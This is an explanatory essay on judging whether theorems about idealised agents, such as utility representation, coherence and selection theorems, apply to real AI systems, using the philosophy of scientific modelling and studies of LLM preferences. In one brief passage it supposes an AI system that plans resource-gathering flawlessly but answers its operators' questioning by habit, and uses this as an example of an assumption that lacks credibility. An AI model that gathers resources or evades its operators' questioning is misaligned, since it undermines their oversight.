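# Judging when formal theorems about agents tell us something about real AI systems

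## What theorems about agents say, and the gap between a proof and a real system

An agent, in economics and computer science, is anything that chooses between actions. Mathematicians have proved many theorems about agents in general. Some show that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximising a single quantity. Others show that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must carry information about its surroundings. Researchers in AI safety have taken up these results, hoping to learn about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Anyone who knows the relevant mathematics can check the proofs, but it is much harder to judge whether a trained AI system resembles the agent in the proof, and whether the conclusion means what people think it means.

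When people use a simplified mathematical description to study a real system, philosophers of science call the description a *model* and the system its *target*. In this sense, a trained language model is a target, despite its name. The part of an AI system that predicts the system's surroundings is called a *world model*.

### One proof and one application

Suppose an agent compares the outcomes on a finite list two at a time, and its comparisons are complete (for any two outcomes, it prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). Then we can give each outcome a number so that the agent prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number. Economists call such an assignment of numbers a *utility function*. To prove that one exists, let each outcome's number be how many outcomes on the list it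 is at least as good as, including itself. If the agent prefers x to y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. The outcome x also counts toward its own number but not toward y's, because y is not at least as good as x, so x has the higher number. If the agent is indifferent between x and y, transitivity gives them the same number. Completeness rules out any other case.

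Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this idea to 23 large language models (LLMs). They drew up 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, repeatedly asked each LLM which of two it would prefer, and fitted utilities to the answers, allowing for some noise. In the largest LLMs, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the LLM preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also implied exchange rates, such as GPT-4o trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They concluded from results like these that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

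Like every theorem, this one is conditional. If the comparisons are complete and transitive, then the numbers exist. The proof does not concern language models, and as *Agent foundations* points out, mathematics does not require axioms or theorems to reflect anything in reality. To support a claim about an LLM with the theorem, a researcher has to show that the LLM meets the premises closely enough and that the formal conclusion means the same thing as the claim in ordinary language.

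Researchers have to measure whether an LLM satisfies a theorem's premises. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the axioms of rational choice as restrictions to test, since they do not follow from how an LLM works. Before any test, researchers also have to decide what in the LLM corresponds to the theory's terms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a translation question, because the classical theory assumes one agent choosing within explicit budgets, whereas tests on LLMs treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the chosen goods.

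Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the premise that there is a single ranking to find. They put the same pairwise questions to five LLMs, either on their own or as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes across categories stayed much the same, but rankings within categories changed a good deal. Exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47, far more than when the question was reworded. The premise may therefore hold closely enough for a claim about which broad kinds of outcome an LLM ranks highest, but hardly for one about how many lives in one country it would trade for a life in another.

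Even where the premises hold, the conclusion may be weaker than it sounds. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven LLMs by the same method, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each LLM to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that LLM's ranking. Blind LLM judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt added a plain exhortation to do well, the resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons, so the judges could detect better work. The LLMs had utility functions in the theorem's sense, but the outcomes they ranked highest did not work as incentives.

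Other evidence points the other way. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, and the largest LLMs named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred LLMs' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences described the LLMs' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier systems because of cost, and they acknowledge that preference-seeking might appear in settings they did not try. These findings are compatible because "the system has preferences" can mean that its choices predict its other choices or that it will work harder for what it ranks highly, and the theorem does not settle whether either is true.

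### States, policies and regret

Most of the theorems are about agents that act over time, and they share a vocabulary. Murphy (2024) defines it in general form in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, but a small example is enough here.

A robot carries parcels in a warehouse for three rounds. At the start of each round it is in one of three *states*: charged, low or dead. It has two *actions*, deliver and recharge. From the charged state, a delivery always succeeds and leaves the battery low. From the low state, a delivery succeeds half the time and leaves the battery low. The other half of the time, the delivery fails and the battery dies, so the robot does nothing for the remaining rounds. Recharging takes a whole round. The *reward function* gives 1 for each parcel delivered and 0 for anything else.

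The chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so the example is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Murphy acknowledges making this assumption for simplicity, along with the assumption that the agent observes the state directly.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. A careful policy for the robot, delivering when charged and recharging when low, brings in exactly two parcels. A hasty policy, delivering every time, brings in one parcel for certain, a second with probability 1/2 and a third with probability 1/4, for an average of 1.75. No policy averages more than 2, so the hasty policy falls short of the best by 0.25, which is its *regret*. Some researchers express regret as a fraction of the best possible result. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines normalised regret as 1 − V/V\*, where V is what the policy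 achieves and V\* is the best any policy could achieve. For the hasty policy, this is 1 − 1.75/2, or 0.125.

A reward function scores single steps, whereas a utility function scores whole outcomes, such as "three parcels by the end". The *expected utility* of a policy is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. If utility is just the number of parcels, the expected utilities are again 2 for the careful policy and 1.75 for the hasty one. Suppose instead that the customer pays a bonus for a complete set, so that one, two and three parcels have utilities of 1, 2 and 5. The hasty policy ends with one parcel half the time, and with two or three a quarter of the time each. Its expected utility is now ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·5 = 2.25, so the careful policy has a regret of 0.25. The robot's behaviour under each policy hasn't changed. The bonus also makes the worth of a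 delivery depend on how many came before it, so the three states no longer suffice for an MDP with this reward, and the modeller would have to add a count of parcels to them.

### Coherence theorems and selection theorems

*There are no coherence theorems* defines a *coherence theorem* as a theorem showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better for the agent in some respect and worse in none. The essay claims that no theorem meets this definition. A critic in the discussion replied that one could dismiss the impossibility theorems about voting the same way. The dispute is about the axioms of expected utility theory and the arguments for them.

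The same essay distinguishes two conclusions that writers draw from arguments of this family, which show that an agent that violates some axiom can end up worse off through a series of trades. Outside AI safety, writers usually conclude that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axiom. Inside AI safety, they further claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy it. This prediction needs some account of how the agents come about and why the process that makes them would weed out the ones that lose in such trades.

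In *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth built a research programme around that need. A *selection theorem* is a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a machine learning system or the pressure to make a profit. Wentworth wants to know the agents' "type signature", a term borrowed from programming. It covers the components that represent an agent (a utility function and a probability distribution, say), what passes between those components and the environment, and how the abstract description relates to the underlying physical system. A theorem usually assumes some of this and derives the rest.

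Coherence theorems are his main illustration. As he presents them, they show that any strategy which is not dominated is equivalent to maximising expected utility. They represent the system with a utility function and a probability distribution, which both take as input the outcomes of bets the environment defines in advance. This representation only has to match the underlying system's behaviour. The theorems need not mention selection. They supply the premise that other strategies do worse, and expecting selection to remove those strategies is a separate step.

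Wentworth expects the programme's core ideas to merge one day into a few fundamental theorems of agency, and thinks good enough results would largely solve the hardest parts of alignment. But in reply to a comment by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, he wrote that current coherence theorems "have major problems in their implicit assumptions", and that these assumptions are the main reason the theorems fail for real agents, especially humans. One such assumption is that the agent has no internal state that affects its preferences, and he noted that systems trained by reinforcement learning often do have internal state. A reviewer of the post, DragonGod, added the assumptions that preferences are complete and do not change with time. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" is the right category for every powerful system, citing base large language models as an exception.

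About two years after the post, Thomas Kwa, another reader, commented that he had seen little research on selection theorems since. The term is now back in use. Nayebi credits Wentworth with this style of argument and proves results about agents with low average regret. For environments that the agent observes fully, the results assume finitely many states and actions, fixed transition probabilities, actions that make some difference, and a way to get from every state to every other. The warehouse robot fails the last condition because it cannot recover from a dead battery.

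After Wentworth's post, Adam Shimi, also an alignment researcher, analyzed how such theorems are supposed to yield knowledge. He separates selection *mechanisms*, such as natural selection or gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn), from selection *criteria*, such as "no sequence of bets guarantees this agent a loss". Existing theorems mostly use criteria, and researchers tend to start from the property they want and look for a criterion that only agents with that property satisfy. Shimi does not think this makes the results worthless, but he sees a danger of building the conclusion into the criterion. Whoever applies the theorem must also explain why a real process would enforce the criterion.

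A broad class of environments makes a theorem easier to prove, because for every flaw in an agent it contains some situation where the flaw makes the agent do worse. But it also makes the theorem harder to apply, because the real setting must be just as varied. Coherence theorems, for instance, need an environment where an inconsistent agent would actually face the bets it would lose.

Shimi also distinguishes theorems by what they conclude. The existing ones constrain behaviour, showing that a selected agent must act in a certain way or be able to do a certain thing. Alignment researchers would much rather have constraints on structure, for instance that the agent contains a separate world model they could locate and inspect. Such results will probably hold only for most selected agents, since a selection process can always produce a makeshift design that performs just as well without the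 structure. An opponent can challenge a theorem of this kind experimentally by showing that training readily finds agents that lack the structure. Shimi offers no procedure for translating a theorem's conclusion back to the real setting. He thinks most applications of theorems go wrong at that step, and he leaves it as an open problem.

### Three kinds of assumption

No real system meets a theorem's premises exactly, so a false assumption does not by itself refute an application of the theorem. It matters what role the assumption plays. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010), a philosophy paper about economic theory, distinguishes three roles. *Substantial assumptions* identify the causal factors that the modeller wants to make claims about, and the modeller hopes these assumptions are true. *Galilean assumptions* set aside a factor known or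 presumed to matter in order to isolate the main mechanism, and modellers know they are false of real systems. *Tractability assumptions* are needed to make the mathematics work, and the modeller hopes that their falsehood does no harm.

Suppose someone uses the warehouse robot to argue that a system rewarded only for deliveries will also look after its battery. We can roughly sort the argument's assumptions as follows.

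| Assumption | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot follows the policy with the highest expected reward | Substantial | The claim is about what pursuing reward leads to |
| A dead battery puts an end to deliveries | Substantial | This is why recharging pays |
| The charger is always free | Galilean | Queues would matter in a real warehouse, but they hide the effect of the battery |
| The battery has three levels and work comes in equal rounds | Tractability | It keeps the arithmetic short |
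| A delivery on a low battery succeeds half the time | Tractability, at first sight | The calculation needed some number |

The assumption in the last row has to be reclassified. Suppose the robot has a low battery and two rounds left, and each delivery on a low battery succeeds with probability p. Recharging and then delivering brings in one parcel, while delivering twice brings in p + p² on average. The second is larger once p exceeds about 0.62, so above that figure the robot does better to neglect its battery. With three rounds left the threshold rises to about 0.75, so the length of the working day, which also looked like bookkeeping, affects the answer too. The value of p was chosen for convenience, but it measures how dangerous a low battery is, which is part of what the argument was about. Kuorikoski and colleagues expect such cases, because one stated assumption can play two roles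 at once, and modellers may move it from one kind to another as they learn what the result depends on.

The same sorting helps with studies of language models. Mazeika and colleagues make a tractability assumption when they treat the utility of each outcome as an independent random draw from a normal distribution. They also ask their questions outside any larger task. Leaving out the larger task is a reasonable Galilean assumption for a claim about how an LLM answers isolated questions, since it removes an influence that would affect the answers. But it is a substantial assumption for the claim that the LLM has one value system that guides it wherever people deploy it, and the shifts that Trhlik and colleagues measured are direct evidence against that assumption.

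## How a model with false assumptions can support a claim about the world

Sorting a model's false assumptions shows which ones might cause problems, but it gives no reason to believe the conclusion. Philosophers of science have proposed two kinds of reason. One, which economists worked out, is that the model's imagined world is so believable that we expect the real world to work the same way. The other, which philosophers of physics worked out, is that the conclusion hardly changes when we correct some of the false assumptions.

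### Used cars and a checkerboard

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Robert Sugden asked what his fellow economists learn from models that describe no real market or city. He examined two models he admired, including George Akerlof's 1970 model of what can happen when sellers know more than buyers.

Suppose used cars differ only in quality, which we measure in dollars and which ranges evenly from $0 to $2,000. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer, so almost any car could be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

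Since buyers cannot tell the cars apart, every car has the same price, p. Owners offer only the cars that are worth less than p to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of average quality is worth 1.5 × p/2 to a buyer, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. At $1,000, the average quality is $500 and buyers will pay no more than $750. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, the average drops to $375, and buyers will pay no more than $562.50. This happens at every price, so nobody sells a car. Akerlof then changed one assumption and supposed that owners don't know the quality of their cars either. Owners now value a car at the average of $1,000 and buyers value it at $1,500, so any price in between suits both.

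Real used cars sell, and Sugden notes that the result is too strong for the fact Akerlof wanted to explain, which is that nearly new cars cost much less than new ones. Sugden takes the model to show a real tendency in an extreme form. A small change to the numbers produces a milder form. If the worst car is worth $500 instead of nothing, the average quality on sale at price p is (500 + p)/2, and buyers will pay any price up to $1,500. Cars worth less than $1,500 can then sell, but owners keep the best ones.

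In a 1978 book, Thomas Schelling modelled racial segregation in American cities by having readers scatter dimes and pennies over an 8 × 8 board, leaving some squares empty. A coin can stay where it is if, for example, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore needs only three like itself, so it can stay even when it is in the minority. The reader moves each coin that doesn't meet this condition to the nearest empty square where it would, and continues until no coin needs to move. When a dime moves away, any dimes next to it lose a neighbour of their own kind, and some of them may then have to move too. The board usually ends up with sharply separate areas of dimes and pennies.

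Akerlof could prove his result, but Schelling's readers have to try out his model to see what it produces. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same pattern. He had no proof that it must appear, so his confidence about arrangements he hadn't tried was an inductive inference, even about the model itself. Schelling's model also starts from a visible effect, segregation, and suggests a cause that is hard to guess from it. Many people assumed that segregation must come from deliberate policy or a strong wish to live apart. A single imagined city where it arises without either shows that it doesn't have to, even if no real city resembles the imagined one.

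### From an imagined world to the real one

Sugden thinks Akerlof and Schelling wanted to show more than that certain outcomes are possible. Akerlof proved that better-informed sellers stop trade when there are two types of trader, car quality is evenly distributed, and buyers value cars at 1.5 times what owners do. He wanted economists to believe that unequal information reduces trade in markets generally. If Schelling had kept to his result, he could have said only that cities would be segregated if people lived on checkerboards, came in two colours, and met the rest of his assumptions. Sugden points out that such a statement is a theorem, not an empirical claim.

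To apply the theorem to a real city, a modeller has to make an inference that deduction cannot justify. Sugden writes F for a possible cause, such as a mild preference about neighbours, and R for a regularity, such as segregation. Within the model, F causes R. He describes three ways to reason from this to a claim about the world.

| Inference | What we know about the real world | What we conclude |
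|---|---|---|
| Explanation | F operates and R occurs | F causes R |
| Prediction | F operates | R occurs |
| Abduction | R occurs | F operates |

One defence of these inferences treats a model as a thought experiment. False assumptions exclude some causes so that the modeller can see what the others do, just as a laboratory shuts out disturbances. Mäki (2009) calls this the experimental moment in modelling. This account fits some of Akerlof's assumptions, such as the absence of guarantees and brand names, which help real buyers judge quality. Sugden objects that it doesn't fit the checkerboard, which Schelling made up, because excluding some of the causes at work in the English city of Norwich would not turn it into a checkerboard.

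Sugden's own defence begins with how we reason from one real place to another. If we find segregation in Baltimore, Detroit and several other industrial cities, we expect to find it in Cleveland, because we think similar forces are at work there. Sugden doubts that Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like a checkerboard. If we can reason from one real city to another, he argues, we can also reason from an imagined city to a real one, provided the imagined city is *credible*. A world is credible if it could have been real, given what we know about how things work.

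He admits that his account of what makes a world credible is only partial. The world's assumptions must fit together. A model whose agents calculate perfectly in one situation and follow crude habits in another has the same fault as a novel in which someone acts out of character, and readers will suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get the result. The assumptions must also fit what we know about causes. Studies of many markets support Akerlof's assumption that prices settle where supply meets demand, and psychological and sociological evidence supports Schelling's assumption that many people dislike being heavily outnumbered.

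A model's details don't have to match any particular place. A novelist whose story needs a middle-aged Englishman can call him Frank and make him 48. In the same way, Sugden says, we should not object when Akerlof makes cars worth 50% more to buyers than to owners. But that number matters more than a character's name. If buyers valued cars at twice their quality or more, they would pay any price up to $2,000 and every car could sell, even though sellers still knew more. That market is about as credible as Akerlof's, so checking a model's credibility would not reveal that the result depends on the number.

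### Whether credibility is evidence

A critic can object that credibility is only a feeling of plausibility, since people find many false stories believable. Sugden partly concedes this. He leans towards David Hume's view that we make inductive inferences because our minds find certain associations natural. Psychologists may be able to explain why two things seem similar to us, but perhaps nobody can show that the judgement is rational. Julian Reiss, a philosopher of economics, objected that Sugden's account relies on subjective judgements. Sugden defended it in *How fictional accounts can explain* (2012), where he holds that an account can explain without being true if it is similar to something real.

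Sugden's appeal to Hume answers the objection that he hasn't justified induction, since nobody else has either. It helps less with the specific inference from a model to the world. When we expect segregation in Cleveland because we found it in Baltimore, we can check how often such expectations come true, but we have no comparable record for expectations based on imagined cities.

Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, disputes the similarity between model cities and real ones. Philosophers usually say that induction is legitimate among members of a *natural kind*, a class such as gold or electrons whose members share properties because of what they are. Sugden's inference would therefore need model cities and real cities to form one natural kind. Hoyningen-Huene says they certainly don't, because the causes at work in a model city are nothing like those in a real one, which the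 model can at best represent.

He thinks the step is abduction, which Sugden lists but wrongly treats as a form of induction. We observe that a city is segregated, and mild preferences would produce segregation in the model, so we conjecture that the city's residents have such preferences. But official policy or strong prejudice would produce segregation too, so the model gives us only a possible explanation. To establish that it is the actual one, we have to show that the model's situation is similar enough to the city's and rule out the alternatives. The model's credibility can't establish either, however high it is. The criticism seems right for explanation and abduction, and it implies that an investigator should next look for evidence that would distinguish mild preferences from the other possible causes.

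Another dispute is about the preferences in Schelling's model. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright pointed to later work by the economists Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend, in which people always prefer more integration and don't mind whether they are in the majority or the minority. The outcome then depends on the layout of the space. Sugden replied in 2009 that this assumption is wholly different from Schelling's, so it casts no doubt on what Schelling conjectured. That is fair, but how well Schelling's model supports a claim about the world then depends heavily on whether real people dislike being outnumbered or simply like integration.

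In the same paper, Sugden regretted having written that Akerlof and Schelling were clearly making claims about the real world. He accepted that many modellers see themselves as exploring concepts, working out what follows from certain ideas without claiming that the world is like that. He still held that the credible-worlds account captures much of what scientists do.

### Putting back what the model left out

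The philosopher Ernan McMullin gave the standard account of de-idealization in 1985. On his account, scientists deliberately simplify a problem, solve it, and then add back what they left out. He called the simplifications Galilean idealizations. The term is broader than the Galilean assumptions of Kuorikoski and colleagues, because it includes simplifications that scientists make only to keep the mathematics manageable. McMullin's main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron orbits a fixed nucleus according to Newton's mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld later allowed for relativity. His version predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's did not, and it reduces to Bohr's when the electron moves much more slowly than light.

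McMullin thought that corrections of this sort succeed because the original model has roughly the right structure. In *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, Bakshi (2022) objects that one version of this argument assumes the match between model and object that McMullin needs to establish. But sometimes we can calculate how much error a false assumption introduces, as in an example that Bakshi takes from the philosopher John Norton.

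Drop a body of unit mass from rest through a medium that resists its motion in proportion to its speed. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the resistance, the speed v changes at the rate dv/dt = g − μv. After time t the speed is

v = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)) = gt − μgt²/2 + μ²gt³/6 − …

Setting μ to zero turns the medium into a vacuum and leaves only the term gt. This overstates the speed by at most μgt²/2, which is a fraction μt/2 of gt. Suppose g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is 0.1 per second. After one second, the vacuum formula gives 9.8 metres per second and the full formula gives 9.3, which is within the 5% bound. After thirty seconds, the bound is 150%, and the vacuum formula gives 294 while the full formula gives 93. So we can safely ignore resistance for the first second but not for half a minute, and we can use the bound to anticipate this.

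We could work out that bound only because we already had a better equation. Even in physics, the better equation can be hard to use. Wayne's *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* discusses Galileo's pendulum, supposedly a textbook example of adding back. Part of the air's drag on a real pendulum grows with the square of its speed. The equation that includes this drag has no exact solution, and the usual method of successive corrections breaks down over long periods. Physicists can still calculate the motion very accurately, but they have to assume that the pendulum keeps swinging regularly. Wayne says they learn this from watching pendulums rather than from the equation.

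### Why modellers cannot simply reverse their steps

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that McMullin's picture misdescribes how people build models. His picture suggests that scientists start with a full description and remove details. Many start instead with something simple, perhaps a set of equations from another field, so they have no removed details to restore. The parts of a model also depend on one another, so changing one can make the whole model unusable. Knuuttila and Morgan therefore describe de-idealization as constructive work and distinguish four kinds of it.

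*Recomposing* a model means changing which causes it includes. Omitted causes may interact with those in the model, and causes that are negligible individually may matter together. *Reformulating* means changing the mathematics. Economists often study savings in an imaginary society of workers and pensioners, and adding children would make the model more realistic but harder to handle. Some mathematical assumptions have no realistic counterpart. For example, a modeller may have to choose between a continuous and a discrete probability distribution for people's valuations, even though it is doubtful that people draw their valuations from a distribution at all.

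*Concretizing* gives content to an abstract concept. Health economists turn "utility" into quality-adjusted life years by scoring a patient's state from 0 for death to 1 for full health. This treats equal steps on the scale as equivalent, which is questionable near the ends. *Situating* fits a model to a particular use or place. When economists applied supply and demand to labour, they had to reinterpret unemployment as a choice of leisure over work. Field experiments on poverty often succeed in one region and fail in another, so each new place may need its own version of the model.

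Correcting one false assumption can require other changes to a model, as one of Knuuttila and Morgan's examples shows. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an economic agent with perfect knowledge and foresight. The obvious correction is to make the agent uncertain, but Knight distinguished risk, where the agent can assign probabilities, from genuine uncertainty, where it can't. He later said that his ideal agent was a slot machine, with no intelligence or power of reasoning. A realistic version would therefore also need the ability to reason, and Knuuttila and Morgan describe adding it as a considerable problem in artificial intelligence.

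### A weaker standard

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that scientists never get back to a full description of reality, because they only ever have more models. But they argue that we can partly justify a model without one, by showing that it is close to a more realistic description in the respects that matter for its purpose. That description may be idealized too, as long as we have reason to think it is less idealized than the model. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the limbs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

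They identify three kinds of procedure. Intra-model de-idealization varies a quantity within one family of models, as we did with μ. As another example, the ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation has a term for each, and as both terms shrink to zero, it becomes the ideal gas law. Physicists can therefore say that the simpler law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature.

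Inter-model de-idealization means looking for the same feature in models of different kinds. Early models of black holes assumed exact symmetries, such as a perfect sphere, and implied a singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. For a long time physicists suspected that the symmetry assumption produced the singularity. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur without exact symmetry, though their theorems define a singularity differently, as a path through spacetime that comes to an end. Their proofs replaced the doubtful symmetry assumption with a more specific one that physicists could investigate, that regions called trapped surfaces exist. Demetrios Christodoulou showed in 2009 that these surfaces form under fairly general conditions.

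In measurement de-idealization, scientists refine a model repeatedly and track the gap between its predictions and their measurements. A first calculation from Newton's law gave only about half of the observed rotation of the moon's orbit, and some astronomers began to doubt the law. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation further and accounted for the rest. Bohr's model had an early success, matching a measured constant of hydrogen to three figures, but its errors in other experiments persisted through every refinement, and physicists abandoned it. Luo and Chua give this history more weight than any single success, because the size and pattern of the errors show where a model is reliable. They grant that some philosophers won't want to call this de-idealization, but they think it still justifies using a model.

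Luo and Chua reject only one part of the earlier criticism, the idea that scientists don't need to check their idealizations against the world. Their evidence comes from physics, where scientists often have trusted theories and precise measurements. Economists have fewer of both, which may be why Knuuttila and Morgan found the work much harder.

### What a theorem about agents would need

Researchers who prove theorems about agents take many of their concepts from economics, and they face the same difficulties. These are easiest to handle when a premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree. If a theorem covers agents with zero regret, a mathematician can try to extend it to agents with small regret and calculate how much the conclusion weakens. Someone then has to measure a real system's regret on the relevant tasks.

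Other premises are either true or false, and making them true may achieve little. For example, the warehouse robot violates Nayebi's condition that every state be reachable from every other. If a mechanic revives a dead robot with probability r in each round, the condition holds for any r above zero. But the robot stays dead for 1/r rounds on average, or 100 rounds when r is 0.01, and any guarantee that depends on the speed of recovery weakens as r shrinks.

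A theorem about preferences also needs separate evidence for each sense of "preference", predictable choice and extra effort. It may need separate evidence for each kind of task too, given the shifts that Trhlik and colleagues measured. Measurement de-idealization further requires predictions precise enough for researchers to track the errors from one system to the next. If a theorem concludes only that some utility function exists, researchers have no predicted quantity to compare with a measurement.

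Applying Sugden's account takes less mathematics and more knowledge of how agents behave. An argument is not credible if it assumes that an AI system plans flawlessly when gathering resources but follows a fixed habit when its operators question it.

We have less of this knowledge about agents that nobody has built. Schelling's readers know how it feels to be the odd one out at a table, and they can compare his coins with real neighbours. Readers of a theorem about future AI systems have to rely on what they know of people or of present systems. Their intuitions about people can mislead them, since an assumption may seem credible only because it is true of people. Zhou and Ackerman's LLMs, for example, did not make more effort to get the outcomes they preferred, though most of us would assume that any agent would.

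We cannot yet check these judgements against the facts either. A claim about future agents is what Sugden calls a prediction, so there is no observed regularity to explain, and we cannot begin Hoyningen-Huene's search for rival explanations. Evidence from present systems can help, as evidence from Baltimore helps us draw conclusions about Cleveland. Sugden remarks that when very different cities share a regularity, the cause is probably not something that differs between them, which makes an inference from a model safer. If AI systems with different designs, training data and tasks all had the property that a theorem predicts, we would have better reason to expect it in their successors, as long as developers kept building them in broadly the same way.

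## Robustness analysis: deriving one result from different assumptions

Modellers often can't tell how much error a false assumption causes, because they have no better equation to compare against. They can still replace the assumption with a different one, perhaps just as false, and see whether they get the same result. Philosophers call this *robustness analysis* and usually trace it to the biologist Richard Levins's 1966 paper *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Levins reckoned that a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Biologists therefore have to simplify, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different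 ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result the models share is less likely to come from any one model's simplifications.

Levins tried this method on the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. One model had two kinds of environment and assumed that all types of organism lost fitness at the same rate away from their ideal conditions. Another allowed a continuous range of environments and fixed only the total fitness that a population could spread across them. Both models supported the claim, but he had used them to find the best-adapted population, without including genes. Because evolution might not produce that population, he built a third model around a single gene with two variants, which also supported the claim.

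### A poison that helps the prey

Philosophers have argued most about an example from the 1920s. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently described a population of V prey and P predators with two equations, which Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, writes as

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Without predators, the prey multiply at rate r. Predators catch them at a rate that depends on the attack rate a, turn each catch into b new predators, and die at rate m. Suppose r is 1, m is 0.5, a is 0.1 and b is 0.5. The prey population is steady when the number of predators is P = r/a = 10, and the predator population is steady when the number of prey is V = m/(ab) = 10. If the populations start at other values, they cycle endlessly, but each still averages 10 over a cycle.

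A poison that raises both death rates by 0.2 lowers the prey's growth rate to 0.8 and raises the predators' death rate to 0.7, so the equilibrium moves to 8 predators and 14 prey. There are more prey even though the poison kills both species, because when predators die faster, the survivors must catch more to keep their numbers steady, and for that they need more prey. Biologists call this effect the *Volterra principle*. A poison that killed only prey would leave the prey at 10 and cut the predators to 8.

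In these equations, prey without predators would multiply forever. To correct this, Weisberg multiplies the prey's growth by (1 − V/K), where K is the *carrying capacity*, the largest number of prey the environment can support. With K at 100, the equilibrium is 10 prey and 9 predators. With the poison, the prey rise to 14 as before, and the predators fall to (1 − 0.14 − 0.2)/0.1, or 6.6. Weisberg then assumes that predators get full, so each catches at most c prey per unit of time, however many prey there are. The last row below uses his formula with c set to 5.

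| Model | Prey without and with poison | Predators without and with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 |
| Carrying capacity of 100 | 10 → 14 | 9 → 6.6 |
| Carrying capacity and limited appetite | 11.2 → 16.4 | 9.9 → 7.5 |

The direction of the effect stays the same even though the numbers change. Other features of the original equations are fragile. For example, adding any carrying capacity, however large, eliminates the endless cycles, so an ecologist shouldn't expect real populations to cycle just because the populations in the original equations do.

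Weisberg describes the procedure in four steps. First, the modeller checks that a varied group of models has a result in common. Second, the modeller looks for the structure that produces this result in each model. Here, the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey, and the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators. Combining the structure and the result gives what Weisberg, following Levins, calls a *robust theorem*: other things being equal, if a system has this structure, a general poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators. Third, the modeller decides what the mathematical symbols stand for in a real lake or field. Fourth, the modeller finds out what would break the connection between the structure and the result.

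In the model with a carrying capacity, the result fails if the poison is strong enough. The predators die out once the poison adds 0.75 to the death rates. Beyond that point, the prey have no more predators to lose, so more poison only reduces their numbers. A poison that adds 0.95 leaves only 5 prey, half as many as before the poison.

In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) also replaced the equations with simulations of individual animals and found the same effect. They distinguish robustness to changes in a model's parameter values, in its structure (such as adding a carrying capacity) and in how it represents the system. Changing the representation is the most thorough test because it replaces many assumptions made for mathematical convenience at once.

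### What agreement is supposed to show

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni divide assumptions into substantial, Galilean and tractability assumptions as part of a defence of robustness analysis in economics. They think robustness analysis guards against error, by showing that a conclusion doesn't depend on a particular false assumption, and identifies which parts of a model the conclusion does depend on.

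Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Firms want to be near customers, and workers want to be near firms, so a region with more of both attracts still more. Krugman found that industry concentrates when large-scale production is much cheaper than small-scale production, firms have a lot of market power and transport is cheap. To avoid modelling a transport industry, he assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. Later economists made transport costs proportional to distance and changed the formula for consumers' preferences. The new assumptions were also unrealistic, but industry still concentrated under the same conditions.

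Another change did alter the result. Krugman's model had no cost for transporting farm goods. When economists added one, industry could spread out again even though manufactured goods were cheap to ship. Kuorikoski and colleagues don't count this against the model. Leaving out a real cause, as Krugman did, is a Galilean assumption, and putting the cause back showed economists that it matters. Losing the result is damaging only when it comes from changing a tractability assumption. If industry had concentrated only when transport costs were modelled as goods melting in transit, the result would have been an artefact of the mathematics.

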